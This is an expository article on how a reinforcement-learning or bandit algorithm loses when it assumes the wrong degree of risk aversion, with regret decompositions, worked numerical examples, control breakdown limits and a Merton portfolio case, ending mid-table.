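# The cost of assuming the wrong degree of risk aversion in a learning algorithm

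## What does it mean for a learner to assume the wrong degree of risk aversion?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. It acts, observes a reward or a cost, and adjusts what it does next. The standard methods are risk-neutral, which means they optimize only the average reward or cost. Many of the people and firms for whom these programs act are risk-averse. They would accept a worse average to avoid a wide spread of outcomes or a small chance of a very bad one.

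In a clinical trial, for instance, the effects of the treatment that works best on average may vary a good deal between patients and harm some of them. A weaker but more consistent treatment may then be preferable, as *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits* (Sani, Lazaric and Munos, 2013) notes. *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits* (Tan, Prashanth and Jagannathan, 2022) gives the example of driving to an important meeting, where one might take a slightly slower route whose travel time hardly varies. The difference in risk between two options can be extreme. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares a coin flip that wins 10 or loses 1 with one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both have an average of 4.5, so a risk-neutral agent has no reason to prefer either.

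An algorithm that serves a risk-averse agent needs a risk-aversion parameter, a number that sets how heavily uncertainty in the outcome counts against an option. A value of zero means the agent is risk-neutral. The parameter can be too high or too low, and the easiest way to get it wrong is to run a standard algorithm, which in effect sets it to zero.

### Policies, bandits and regret

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation the learner may meet. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, also allow the rule to be random, so that it gives each action a probability. The learner often repeats the same task. Each run, called an episode, lasts a fixed number of steps. The system then starts afresh, and the algorithm uses the data it has gathered so far to choose its next policy. Xu, Gao and He (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Episodic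 Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Regulator*, give the example of a financial institution that has to sell a large holding within a day and faces a new sale the next morning.

The simplest such problem is the bandit, named after the slot machine. In each round, a gambler plays one of several machines, called arms, and sees only what that machine pays. Learning more about an uncertain arm therefore uses a round that the gambler could have spent on the arm that looks best.

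Regret measures how much the learner loses along the way. It is the total shortfall, over all rounds or episodes, against an agent that follows the best policy from the start. In a bandit it has a convenient form:

Regret = sum over all arms of (gap of the arm) × (number of times the learner plays it),

where the gap is the amount by which the arm falls short of the best one. An arm with a gap of 0.2 that the learner plays a thousand times adds 200. In the textbook version the gap is a difference between averages. For a risk-averse agent one puts a risk score in place of the average and leaves the rest as it is.

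Sani and colleagues also score the variance of the learner's whole stream of rewards, which adds a second term to the regret, called exploration risk. For example, a learner that switches between two arms with fixed but different rewards gets a variable stream, even though neither arm has any variance.

### Three ways to score risk

There is no agreed definition of risk, but three scores account for most of the work on learning algorithms.

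The exponential criterion, also known as entropic risk, gives a random cost Z the score

(1/γ) log E exp(γZ),

where E stands for the average over all possible outcomes and γ is the risk-aversion parameter. Lower is better. The exponential function inflates high costs far more than low ones, so with a positive γ the bad outcomes weigh more than their probability alone would warrant; a negative γ gives a taste for risk. A certain cost of c scores exactly c, whatever the value of γ. The score of a gamble is thus the sure cost that the agent finds equally bad, which economists call the certainty equivalent, and differences in score are in the same units as the costs themselves.

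At γ = 0 the formula divides by zero, and it takes a short calculation to see what happens nearby. Expanding the exponential gives

E exp(γZ) = 1 + γ E[Z] + (γ²/2) E[Z²] + O(γ³),

where O(γ³) stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as γ³. Since log(1 + x) = x − x²/2 + …, taking the logarithm gives

log E exp(γZ) = γ E[Z] + (γ²/2)(E[Z²] − E[Z]²) + O(γ³).

The bracket is the variance of Z. Dividing by γ leaves

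(1/γ) log E exp(γZ) = E[Z] + (γ/2) Var(Z) + O(γ²).

As γ goes to zero, only the mean remains, which is the risk-neutral case. For small γ, the agent behaves as if each unit of variance added γ/2 to the mean cost. The first term the approximation drops is γ²/6 times the third central moment, a measure of lopsidedness, so for costs with a long upper tail, the mean and variance alone make the gamble look somewhat better than it is. For normally distributed costs, all the later terms vanish and the formula is exact. *Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Entropic Risk Bandits* (Ang, Lim and Chang, 2021) uses the same identity for rewards, with the sign of the mean reversed.

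The meaning of the parameter γ depends on the units in which costs are measured, as Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*. Changing from euros to cents multiplies every cost by 100, which has the same effect on choices as multiplying γ by 100. A value of γ that is right for costs in euros is therefore 100 times too large for costs in cents.

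Under the mean-variance criterion, in the form that Sani and colleagues use, the learner minimises the reward's variance minus ρ times its mean. Here ρ is risk tolerance, so a larger ρ means less risk aversion. At ρ = 0 only the variance counts, and as ρ grows without limit the problem becomes one of maximising the mean. For small γ this criterion nearly coincides with the exponential one, with ρ = 2/γ. *Stable Policy Learning* (2026) shows, for agents whose dislike of a given gamble does not change with their wealth, that choosing among candidates by mean and variance loses little certainty equivalent if the error of the mean-variance approximation is uniformly small across them.

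Variance penalises unexpectedly good outcomes as much as bad ones. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes account only of the bad end. At level α, it is the average outcome in the worst fraction α of cases, so at α = 0.05 a policy's score is its average result in the worst 5% of cases. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023) note in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* that CVaR equals the mean at α = 1, where every case is included, and approaches the worst possible outcome as α approaches zero.

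| Criterion | What the learner does | Risk-neutral case | Most cautious case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | minimises (1/γ) log E exp(γZ) for a cost Z | γ → 0 | γ → ∞: the worst outcome |
| Mean-variance | minimises variance − ρ × mean reward | ρ → ∞ | ρ = 0: variance only |
| CVaR | maximises the average reward in the worst fraction α | α = 1 | α → 0: the worst outcome |

Papers define their risk parameters differently, so someone who copies a value from one paper into another's code can easily get an algorithm with the opposite attitude to risk. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) applies the exponential criterion to rewards, which the learner maximises, so a positive parameter means risk-seeking. In *Stable Policy Learning*, ρ is the weight on the variance, so a larger ρ means less tolerance for risk. Tan and colleagues define CVaR by the upper tail, so their level 0.95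 covers only the most extreme 5% of cases, whereas 0.95 in the table's convention is almost risk-neutral.

### Whose risk aversion counts

The algorithm that makes the choices is usually separate from the agent whose attitude to risk is at issue. Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate this with two diners, Nate and Kate, who both value a fashionable restaurant more than twice as highly as a mediocre one. The fashionable restaurant takes no reservations, and they have about an even chance of getting a table there. They are certain to get one at the mediocre restaurant. Nate takes the chance, but Kate prefers the certain table. An assistant that knew only their rankings and the odds could not plan both evenings well, and a risk-neutral assistant would wrongly send Kate to the fashionable restaurant.

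Such an assistant could be a proxy that copies its user's attitude to risk, or an off-the-shelf tool whose attitude the developer fixes or keeps within limits. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss the case for each. Either way, someone has to decide the true value, γ, which is the degree of risk aversion used to judge whether results are good or bad. The algorithm runs with the assumed value, γ̂.

In practice, the user sets γ̂ as an input. The algorithm of Ang and colleagues lists "Risk parameter γ" as its first input, and the bandit algorithm of Wang and colleagues begins with the risk tolerance. Neither algorithm compares the number with anyone's preferences. Xu and colleagues explicitly distinguish the true value from the assumed one. In simulations of a linear control problem with quadratic costs, they set the true value at 0.1 and also ran their algorithm with 0.05, 0.2 and 0.

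Regret always goes by the true value. Write J(π) for the score of a policy π at the true γ, π\* for the policy that is best at γ, and π̂ for the policy that is best at γ̂. If the learner follows the policy π in some round, and costs are what matters, its regret in that round is

J(π) − J(π\*) = [J(π) − J(π̂)] + [J(π̂) − J(π\*)].

The first bracket is learning regret, which comes from not yet knowing the system and fades as data accumulate. The second is the misspecification loss, Δ. It cannot be negative, because no policy performs better than π\* at γ. It also does not fade, because once the algorithm has learned the system, it follows the policy that is optimal for γ̂, the parameter it was given. Scoring the same run at γ̂ would hide Δ, and a learner with a badly wrong parameter would appear to have nothing left to improve.

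Some of the bandit literature uses almost the same words for a different problem. In *Stochastic Multi-armed Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023), a "mis-specified risk parameter" is an underestimate of how noisy the rewards are, and the learner still aims for the best average reward. *Bandit algorithms* (Ashutosh, Kagrecha and colleagues, 2020) showed the underlying result, that an algorithm built for one level of noise may fail to learn properly at another, and this result does not concern anyone's attitude to risk.

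### An example with two options

Suppose a learner chooses in every round between two options with normally distributed costs. Option A has mean 10 and variance 1; option B has mean 9 and variance 25. The agent's true γ is 0.1, and the exponential score is the mean plus γ × variance/2.

Adding the charge for risk to the mean gives A a score of 10 + 0.05 = 10.05 and B a score of 9 + 1.25 = 10.25. Lower scores are better, so the agent is better off with A. A risk-neutral learner compares only the means, so once it knows them, it picks B every round. The misspecification loss is 0.20 per round, because B's charge for risk is 1.20 higher and its mean is only 1 lower.

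This loss doesn't show up in the average bill, which is lower with B. Playing many rounds doesn't remove it either. The average cost per round settles down, but the variance of the total grows with every round, and under the exponential criterion the scores of independent costs add. Over a hundred rounds, A scores 1,005 and B scores 1,025.

The two options tie when 10 + γ/2 = 9 + 25γ/2, which gives γ = 1/12, or about 0.083. B is the better choice below that value, and A is better above it. Marthe and colleagues use the term "breakpoint" for a value at which the best policy changes.

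### Three kinds of error

The risk-neutral learner in the example assumes neutrality. This can happen without anyone deciding on it, because the assumption is built into the standard tools. Sani and colleagues observe that their mean-variance algorithm becomes UCB1, a widely used bandit algorithm, as ρ goes to infinity, so anyone who runs UCB1 for a risk-averse client has in effect chosen to assume neutrality.

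A designer can also account for risk aversion but assume the wrong level. If the true value is 0.1 and the designer assumes 0.05, which is below the breakpoint, the learner still picks B and loses the same 0.20 per round as a risk-neutral learner. If the designer assumes 0.2, the learner picks A and loses nothing, even though 0.2 is further from the true value.

Using the wrong kind of risk measure is harder to correct, because there may be no right parameter value. For normally distributed costs, CVaR equals the mean plus k times the standard deviation, where k depends only on α, while the exponential score adds a multiple of the variance. A and B have standard deviations of 1 and 5. CVaR gives B the same 1.20 penalty for its extra risk as the true criterion does if k = 0.3, which corresponds to α of about 0.83. If both standard deviations are ten times as large, the matching k is 3, and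 α has to fall to about 0.0035. No single α works for both pairs, and a learner with α tuned on the first pair would not be nearly risk-averse enough on the second.

There can be good reasons to optimize an exponential criterion even when the user prefers another measure of risk. Marthe and colleagues point out that practitioners often prefer CVaR and similar measures because they are easier to interpret, but that among non-linear scores of the total reward, only the exponential one allows dynamic programming, the efficient method that works backwards from the last step. A policy that is best for CVaR usually has to keep track of the reward accumulated so far, so it takes much more computation to find. They instead find the best policies for the exponential criterion over the whole range of its parameter, then choose among these using the measure the user prefers. They show that this can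 closely approximate the best policy for that measure, and it means nobody has to guess the parameter in advance.

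## How does regret grow over time when the assumed value is wrong?

With a wrong value, regret eventually grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Adding up the two parts of each round's regret, learning regret and misspecification loss, over N rounds or episodes gives

Regret(N) = Σ [J(π_k) − J(π̂)] + N × Δ(γ̂, γ),

where π_k is the policy that the learner follows in round k and π̂, as before, is the best one for γ̂. The equation holds exactly in any problem where total regret is a sum over rounds, as it is in the control problem of Xu and colleagues.

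If the assumed value is right, Δ is zero and only learning regret remains. It typically grows like log N in favourable problems and like √N in harder ones. Running ten times as long adds a fixed amount in the log N case and roughly triples the total in the √N case. Xu and colleagues prove both rates for their problem, up to slowly growing factors. For bandits under the mean-variance criterion, *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit Problems under Mean-Variance Measure* (Vakili and Zhao, 2016) shows that the best possible rate is log N for a given set of arms, and N^(2/3) if the arms are the worst possible for that N. *A Unifying Theory of Thompson Sampling for Continuous Risk-Averse Bandits* (Chang and Tan, 2021) proves that one type of algorithm achieves the best possible long-run regret for CVaR and several other risk measures. In all these results, the algorithm runs with the same parameter that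 is used to measure its regret.

In the earlier example with two options, a risk-neutral learner prefers B and loses 0.20 each time it plays B. If it tries A 100 times in 10,000 rounds, its regret is 0.20 × 9,900 = 1,980. A correctly specified learner that tries B 100 times has a regret of 20. If the number of times each learner tries the option it doesn't prefer grows like log N, their regrets after 100,000 rounds are 19,975 and 25.

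In this example, the risk-neutral learner's learning regret is negative. Its misspecification loss over 10,000 rounds is 2,000, but the 100 rounds in which it tried A reduced its regret by 20. An algorithm that stopped choosing A sooner would learn faster by its own risk-neutral standard but do slightly worse by the user's.

### When the growth is linear

Regret grows at the rate Δ per round only if the learner settles on the policy that is best for γ̂ and that policy is suboptimal at the true γ.

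A learner that assumed 0.2 in the example would still pick A, so its regret would grow only like log N. Other kinds of misspecification can be harmless too. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) studies bandit algorithms whose model of the rewards is wrong. In the worst case, their regret grows linearly, at a rate set by the size of the model error. But it can grow more slowly than N even when the model error is larger than the gap between the best arm and the others, because a learner can be wrong about the value of every arm and still choose the best one.

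The learner settles on π̂ only if its estimates of the system converge, and the data for those estimates come from its own, wrong policy. In control problems, the estimates can fail to converge. Xu and colleagues consider a system in which the next state is Ax + Bu plus noise, where x is the current state, u is the control, and the learner does not know the matrices A and B. The best control is a multiple of the state, u = Kx. If K were the same at every step, the learner could estimate only A + BK from the data, not A and B separately. Their faster algorithm therefore requires K to vary enough over the steps of an episode. When γ̂ is wrong, the K computed from γ̂ must meet this requirement, because that policy produces the data. Their other algorithm adds random noise to the controls, which should make the estimates converge whether or not γ̂ is correct. If the estimates do not converge,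 the learner may get stuck on a policy that is neither π̂ nor the optimal one, and Δ no longer describes its long-run loss.

*Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification* (Lee, Rantzer and Matni, 2024) proves a counterpart for learners with a wrong model of the system. The learner builds its model from a fixed set of components that cannot quite reproduce the true system. Over T time steps, the bound on its regret has one part that grows like log² T or √T, depending on the information the learner is given in advance, and another part proportional to T. The linear part dominates only when T is large.

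The same holds for a wrong γ̂, so a short run can hide the misspecification loss. If learning regret were 100 × log N and Δ were 0.20, the misspecification loss would exceed learning regret only after about 4,200 rounds. In simulations of a cart balancing a pole, Lee and colleagues found that the learner with the wrong components started with much lower regret than one that learned the system from scratch, because it needed to estimate only five or six numbers instead of twenty, but it fell behind later. A wrong γ̂ doesn't reduce the number of values to estimate in the problem of Xu and colleagues, where the learner has to estimate the same two matrices whatever value it assumes.

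### Why more experience does not help

The algorithms of Xu and colleagues first estimate A and B by least squares, fitting each observed state to the previous state and control. They then compute the best policy for those estimates, working backwards from the end of the episode, and alternate between these two steps. The risk-aversion parameter enters only the second step. More data make the estimates of A and B more accurate, but no observation of states or costs can show that γ̂ should have been 0.1 rather than 0.05. Even the exact distribution of costs under every policy would not show which distribution the user prefers. Learning that would require a different kind of data, such as the user's past choices.

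This makes a wrong γ̂ harder to repair than a wrong model. Lee and colleagues suggest that their learner could also estimate the system from scratch in the background and switch to those estimates once they were more accurate than the restricted model, which might remove the linear term. This would work because the data contain information about the system, whereas a learner with a wrong γ̂ has no comparable estimate to switch to.

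Some wrong objectives do less harm as data accumulate. In *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the learner is averse to its own uncertainty about the arms, rather than to variation in their rewards. That uncertainty shrinks with more data, and so does the learner's caution. After a slight adjustment to the algorithm, its regret by the ordinary risk-neutral standard grows at most like √(T ln³ T), so the average regret per round tends to zero. The bound on regret by the learner's own standard is only a little lower, at √(T ln T). With γ̂, the learner is instead averse to randomness in the outcomes themselves, which more data does not reduce.

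### A slower approach to the wrong policy

A wrong value can also increase the regret incurred during learning. The score J is flat at its best point, so a small step away from that point changes J very little. The policy that is best for γ̂ lies where J slopes, so a step of the same size changes J more.

In symbols, suppose that a number K describes the policy and that estimation error moves it by ε. Then

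J(K + ε) − J(K) ≈ J′(K) ε + ½ J″(K) ε².

At the true optimum, J′ is zero, so the cost is about ε². *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proved this for risk-neutral control with quadratic costs, improving on an earlier guarantee proportional to ε. As *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022) explains, the loss from acting on the estimates as if they were exact then falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of observations. At the optimum for a wrong γ̂, J′ is generally not zero, so the cost can be about ε.

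For example, suppose that an investor decides in each round how many units x of an asset to hold. The gain per unit is normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 1, and the true γ is 0.1. Counting gains as negative costs, the score is

J(x) = −x + 0.05x².

The best holding is 10 units, which scores −5. A learner that assumes γ = 0.05 aims for 20 units, which score 0, so Δ is 5 per round. If the learner knows the variance but estimates the mean gain as 1 + ε, then with the right γ it holds 10(1 + ε) units and its learning regret is 5ε². With the wrong γ it holds 20(1 + ε) units and its learning regret is 20ε + 20ε². When the estimate is 10% too high, the learning regret is 0.05 with the right γ and 2.2 with the wrong one, which also incurs Δ.

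The total regret depends on how fast the errors shrink. In the two algorithms of Xu and colleagues, they shrink roughly like k^(−1/2) and k^(−1/4), where k is the number of episodes so far. The second is slower because the noise that the algorithm adds to the controls fades over time, and so does the information about B that the noise provides. Summing the squared errors over N episodes gives a total that grows like log N for the first algorithm and √N for the second. Without squaring, the totals grow like √N and N^(3/4).

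| Estimation error after k episodes | Learning regret, right value | Bound on learning regret, wrong value | Misspecification loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| k^(−1/2) | log N | √N | N × Δ |
| k^(−1/4) | √N | N^(3/4) | N × Δ |

Xu and colleagues prove their bounds only for the right γ, so the column for a wrong value is deduced from the slope of J. That column gives an upper bound on regret, because a first-order error can lower regret as well as raise it. If the investor's estimate is 10% too low, the holding falls to 18 units, which is closer to the true optimum, and learning regret is −1.8. The average learning regret over the two cases is 0.2, which is again of order ε².

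The errors cancel far less within a single run, because the learner averages over all the data it has gathered, so an estimate that starts too high tends to stay too high for a while. In the investor's problem, learning regret over 1,000 rounds averages about 150 with the wrong γ and 37 with the right one. With the wrong γ, its standard deviation across runs is nearly 900 and grows like √N. The misspecification loss over the same period is 5,000.

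Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) prove the closest analogous result in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*. They compare two ways of making a decision from n observations when the assumed family of probability distributions is wrong. The first fits the distribution to the data and then optimises. Its loss approaches a fixed amount, with an error of order 1/√n that is approximately normal and centred on zero, so positive and negative errors offset each other on average here too. The second chooses the distribution whose recommended decision would have performed best on the data. Its loss approaches a fixed amount that is no larger than the first method's, and its error shrinks like 1/n because the method approaches the lowest loss that the wrong family allows. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average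 Approximation* (2023) had already shown that these fixed losses remain however much data there is, whereas choosing the decision directly by its average performance on the data brings the loss to zero. That remedy requires scoring past outcomes by the right objective, which a learner with the wrong γ̂ would not do.

In every case, N × Δ grows faster than the extra learning regret. If all constants are one, the terms after 10,000 episodes are 100 for √N, 1,000 for N^(3/4) and 10,000 for N. Slower learning therefore matters mainly in short runs or when Δ is small.

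### Cumulative and averaged regret

The same loss can look different depending on whether a paper reports total or averaged regret. Vakili and Zhao report total regret, which eventually rises in a straight line when the assumed value is wrong. Sani and colleagues divide regret by the number of rounds, which turns the line into a curve that flattens out at Δ. In the example with options A and B, the risk-neutral learner's averaged regret is 0.198 after 10,000 rounds and approaches 0.20, while the correctly specified learner's is 0.002 and approaches zero. A flat curve of averaged regret means that the learner has stopped improving, but only the curve's height shows whether it has settled on the right option.

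The two criteria also measure loss in different units. With γ = 0.1, the matching risk tolerance in the mean-variance criterion is ρ = 2/γ = 20. Option A then scores 201 and option B scores 205, so a loss of 0.20 per round under the exponential criterion is a loss of 4 per round under the mean-variance criterion.

Mean-variance regret has a further complication if it is computed from the learner's whole sequence of rewards, because it then includes exploration risk, the charge for switching between arms. For two arms, the exact formula of Vakili and Zhao implies that regret per round is approximately

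pΔ + p(1 − p)Γ²,

where p is the share of rounds spent on the worse arm and Γ is the difference between the two means. The second part is the charge for switching. It is largest when the learner divides its time equally and disappears when it stays with one arm. A learner that has settled on B therefore pays 4 per round and nothing for switching. One that alternates between A and B pays 2 for the rounds spent on B and 0.25 for switching.

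With this kind of regret, a loss can't be assigned to a single round, because the effect of each choice depends on all the others. Even when the arms' reward distributions are known, the best policy may switch between arms. Vakili and Zhao give a two-round example, where lower scores are better, in which always playing the better arm scores 1, while a policy that sometimes changes arms after seeing the first reward scores below 0.7. But they show that as long as one arm is strictly best, the advantage of such policies stays below a fixed amount however long the run. The decomposition still holds for the whole run, and the linear part is still N × Δ. *Index-Based Policy for Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit* (2018) finds a similar extra term for CVaR that vanishes in the risk-neutral case. Its bound on averaged regret falls like √(log n / n), compared with log n / n for a risk-neutral learner.

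Because of the switching charge, averaged regret can level off above zero even when the parameter is right. Sani and colleagues show this for ρ = 0, where only variance counts, using two arms with fixed but different rewards. Both arms have zero variance, so their main algorithm plays each half the time and has a regret of Γ²/4 per round however long it runs. A second algorithm avoids this by exploring for a set period and then staying with one arm. Its averaged regret falls at least as fast as n^(−1/3), which matches the n^(2/3) that Vakili and Zhao proved to be the best possible worst-case rate for total regret. Plotting the two parts of regret separately, as Sani and colleagues do in one simulation, helps distinguish a wrong parameter from endless switching, because a learner that has settled on the wrong arm has almost no switching charge.

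## How does the loss depend on the size and direction of the error?

Over a long run, the effect of a wrong value depends mainly on the size of the misspecification loss Δ. In the example with two options, Δ was zero unless the error changed the choice. When the action can vary smoothly, like the force a motor applies or the share of savings in stocks, almost any error changes the action and makes Δ positive. If the error is small, Δ is tiny.

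### Why small errors cost so little

Because the score J is flat at its best point, small estimation errors cost little when the assumed value is right. The same flatness limits the cost of a small error in the parameter itself. If a\*(γ) is the best action for γ, then

Δ = J(a\*(γ̂)) − J(a\*(γ)) ≈ ½ J″ × (a\*(γ̂) − a\*(γ))².

The best action moves roughly in proportion to the error in the parameter. If s is the rate at which it moves, then

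Δ ≈ ½ J″ s² × (γ̂ − γ)².

An error one tenth the size therefore causes about one hundredth of the loss. A designer who starts from a risk-neutral algorithm and corrects only half of the error removes about three quarters of the loss, so even a rough estimate of γ can help a good deal. The loss from a given error depends on J″, which measures how sharply the score falls when the action is wrong, and on s, which measures how strongly the action responds to the parameter. Both can change with γ.

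Other small departures from the best policy cause little loss for the same reason. *Merton's Problem with Recursive Perturbed Utility* (Dai, Dong and Jia, 2026) studies investors who like some randomness in their decisions. The investor's average portfolio moves away from the standard one in proportion to the weight on that preference, but the relative loss of wealth is of a higher order in that weight.

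A little caution also hardly raises the average cost, because that cost is at its minimum, and therefore flat, at the risk-neutral policy. *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (Moehle, 2021) gives an example with a battery that supplies an uncertain demand for power. Compared with a standard controller that replaces uncertain quantities with their expected values, a risk-averse one made a very bad outcome less likely and had a negligible effect on average performance.

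### A one-step control problem

Xu and colleagues study a control problem called the linear exponential-of-quadratic regulator (LEQR) because it applies the exponential criterion to quadratic costs. Its smallest version has a single number as its state and lasts one step, so Δ can be calculated exactly.

The state starts at x₀ = 1. The controller chooses u, and the next state is x₁ = x₀ + u + w, where w is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The total cost is x₀² + u² + x₁², so it is low when the controller brings the state close to zero without using much control. The score is (1/γ) log E exp(γ/2 × total cost).

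Only x₁ is random, and its mean is 1 + u. For γ below 1, averaging over the noise gives

E exp(γx₁²/2) = (1 − γ)^(−1/2) × exp(γ(1 + u)² / [2(1 − γ)]),

and the score becomes

J(u) = ½(1 + u²) + (1 + u)² / [2(1 − γ)] − log(1 − γ) / (2γ).

The last term is the cost of noise that no control can prevent. Setting the slope of J to zero gives u + (1 + u)/(1 − γ) = 0, so the best control is

u = −1/(2 − γ).

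A risk-neutral controller uses u = −0.5, which moves the state halfway to zero on average. As γ approaches 1, the best control approaches −1, which would move the state all the way to zero on average. A more cautious controller acts more forcefully in this problem because the criterion gives extra weight to outcomes in which noise pushes the state further from zero.

The score is exactly quadratic in u, with second derivative (2 − γ)/(1 − γ). Multiplying half of this by the squared difference between the two controls gives

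Δ = (γ̂ − γ)² / [2(1 − γ)(2 − γ)(2 − γ̂)²].

| True γ | Assumed γ̂ | Control | Loss per episode | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.500 | 0.00073 | 1.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.513 | 0.00019 | 1.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.556 | 0.00090 | 1.29 |
| 0.9 | 0 | −0.500 | 0.92 | 2.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | −0.645 | 0.38 | 2.23 |

When the true γ is 0.1, the loss from assuming risk neutrality is about 0.06% of the best score. At that rate, the loss would take nearly 1,800 episodes to add up to the best policy's score for one episode. Assuming a γ of 0.05 instead of 0 halves the error and cuts the loss by almost three quarters, in line with the quadratic law.

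When the true γ is 0.9, assuming neutrality raises the score by 41% above its best value, so the total loss over three episodes exceeds the best score for one. The error is nine times as large as when the true γ is 0.1, and its square is 81 times as large, but the loss is about 1,260 times as large. The rest of the increase comes mostly from the factor 1 − γ in the denominator, which falls from 0.9 to 0.1. For an agent with a true γ of 0.9, the best control has a moderately higher average cost than the neutral control but much less risk. It raises half the average cost from 1.25 to 1.42 and lowers the score from 3.15 to 2.23.

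The quadratic law is only approximate for errors of this size. At a true γ of 0.9, halving the error reduces the loss from 0.92 to 0.38, a 58% reduction rather than the 75% implied by the quadratic law.

### When the assumed value is too high

If the true γ is 0.1, the loss rises to 0.24 as γ̂ approaches 1, with no sign that the calculation will fail at γ̂ = 1. It fails because the probability of a large noise value w falls like exp(−w²/2), while the criterion weights it by exp(γ̂w²/2). Once γ̂ reaches 1, the weights grow at least as fast as the probabilities shrink, so the average is infinite. Every control then has an infinite score, and the algorithm cannot use the scores to choose among them.

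The failure can go unnoticed in a program, because the formula −1/(2 − γ̂) still returns a number. For γ̂ = 1.5, it gives a control of −2, which overshoots zero, and the loss at a true γ of 0.1 is 2.3 per episode. For γ̂ = 3, it gives +1, which pushes the state away from zero. Xu and colleagues exclude such values with a condition on their general equations, and a program needs to check that condition separately.

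Moehle describes how the best score can be finite for one γ and infinite for a larger one, which is known as "neurotic breakdown". The γ at which this happens depends on the system. For linear systems, *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (2019) gives a condition in which the risk parameter is multiplied by the variance of the noise. So if the noise in the one-step example had a variance of 4, the limit on γ̂ would fall from 1 to 0.25. A designer who copied a value that worked in a less noisy system could easily exceed this limit.

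The control literature therefore treats finding the range of workable values as the first step. *Risk-sensitive control for a class of diffusions with jumps* (2019) calls it important to determine where breakdown does not occur. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) notes that when the condition behind a result about the best control fails, the optimization problem has become infeasible, which does not contradict the result.

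Breakdown can occur only if costs have no upper limit. If they have one, the exponential score cannot exceed it, and every value of γ̂ gives a well-defined problem. A different way of handling risk can also avoid breakdown. *Linear Quadratic Control with Risk Constraints* (2021) compares the exponential controller with one that minimises average cost subject to a limit on risk. The two behaved similarly while the exponential parameter was below 0.006. At 0.006, the exponential controller needed more control effort to hold the state about equally well. The constrained controller remained well-behaved at every setting, including the most cautious.

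### When the risk-neutral policy has an infinite cost

Assuming too low a value can fail just as completely if the problem lasts two steps, because the first noise then affects everything that follows. This doesn't happen in the one-step problem, where any fixed control has a finite score as long as the true γ is below 1.

Suppose that after the first step the state is x₁, and that the controller then applies u₁ = −k x₁. The final state is (1 − k)x₁ plus new noise. Averaging over that noise as before gives, apart from a constant, a score of ½Sx₁² for the rest of the episode, where

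S = 1 + k² + (1 − k)²/(1 − γ).

The state x₁ contains noise of variance 1 from the first step, so the average of exp(γSx₁²/2) is finite only if γS is below 1. The first control shifts the mean of x₁ but does not affect this condition, which depends on k.

The best k is 1/(2 − γ), the same as in the one-step problem. It gives S = (3 − γ)/(2 − γ), and the condition γS < 1 becomes

γ² − 4γ + 2 > 0, so γ < 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586.

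The risk-neutral policy uses k = ½. It gives S = 5/4 + 1/[4(1 − γ)], and the condition becomes

5γ² − 10γ + 4 > 0, so γ < 1 − 1/√5 ≈ 0.553.

For a true γ between 0.553 and 0.586, the best policy has a finite score, but the risk-neutral policy's score is infinite. Above 0.586, every policy has an infinite score, so the criterion can't be used to tell good policies from bad ones.

The loss grows quickly before it becomes infinite. At a true γ of 0.3, the risk-neutral policy loses 0.07 per episode against a best score of 2.55. At 0.5 it loses 1.13 against 3.44, and at 0.55 it loses 22.6 against 4.11. The quadratic law does not predict this increase because it applies only to small errors around a given true value.

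Repeating the calculation for longer episodes gives the following limits on the true γ.

| Steps per episode | Risk-neutral policy has a finite score below | Best policy has a finite score below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.553 | 0.586 |
| 3 | 0.428 | 0.519 |
| Very many | 0.276 | 0.500 |

Both limits fall as the episode gets longer, and the gap between them widens. In a long episode, an agent with a true γ of 0.4 could do reasonably well with the right policy, while the risk-neutral policy would have an infinite score. The limits in the right-hand column also apply to the assumed value, so a γ̂ of 0.55 works for two steps, but the same algorithm has no valid solution for three. When Xu and colleagues varied the episode length, they stayed within such a limit by lowering γ from 0.1 to 0.01 so that their equations would have a solution in every case.

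Even the correct γ̂ can fail while the learner is still estimating the system. Suppose the learner in the two-step problem wrongly estimates that the state grows by half in each step before control and noise. The limit on γ̂ for that estimated system is about 0.41, so a correct γ̂ of 0.5 would have no valid solution until the estimate improved.

### What the error costs an investor

Merton's portfolio problem has an equally simple formula for the loss, but the asymmetry is reversed. An investor keeps a share m of wealth in a risky asset with expected return μ and volatility σ, and the rest earns the riskless rate r. The parameter γ is now the investor's constant relative risk aversion, so the best share doesn't depend on wealth. This is equivalent to using the exponential criterion with parameter γ − 1 and the negative logarithm of wealth as the cost. An investor with γ = 0 is still risk-neutral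 about wealth itself.

The certainty equivalent of the investor's wealth grows each year at the rate

g(m) = r + (μ − r)m − ½γσ²m².

This is highest at m\* = (μ − r)/(γσ²). An adviser who assumes γ̂ chooses (μ − r)/(γ̂σ²) instead. Since g is quadratic in m, the yearly loss is ½γσ² times the squared difference between the two shares, which works out as

Δ = (θ²/2γ) × (γ/γ̂ − 1)²,

where θ = (μ − r)/σ is the excess return divided by the volatility. The loss of the investor in the previous section, who bought a number of units instead of a share of wealth, has the same form.

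For an excess return of 6%, a volatility of 20% and a true γ of 4, the losses are as follows.

| Assumed γ̂ | Share in the risky asset | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150% | 10.1% |
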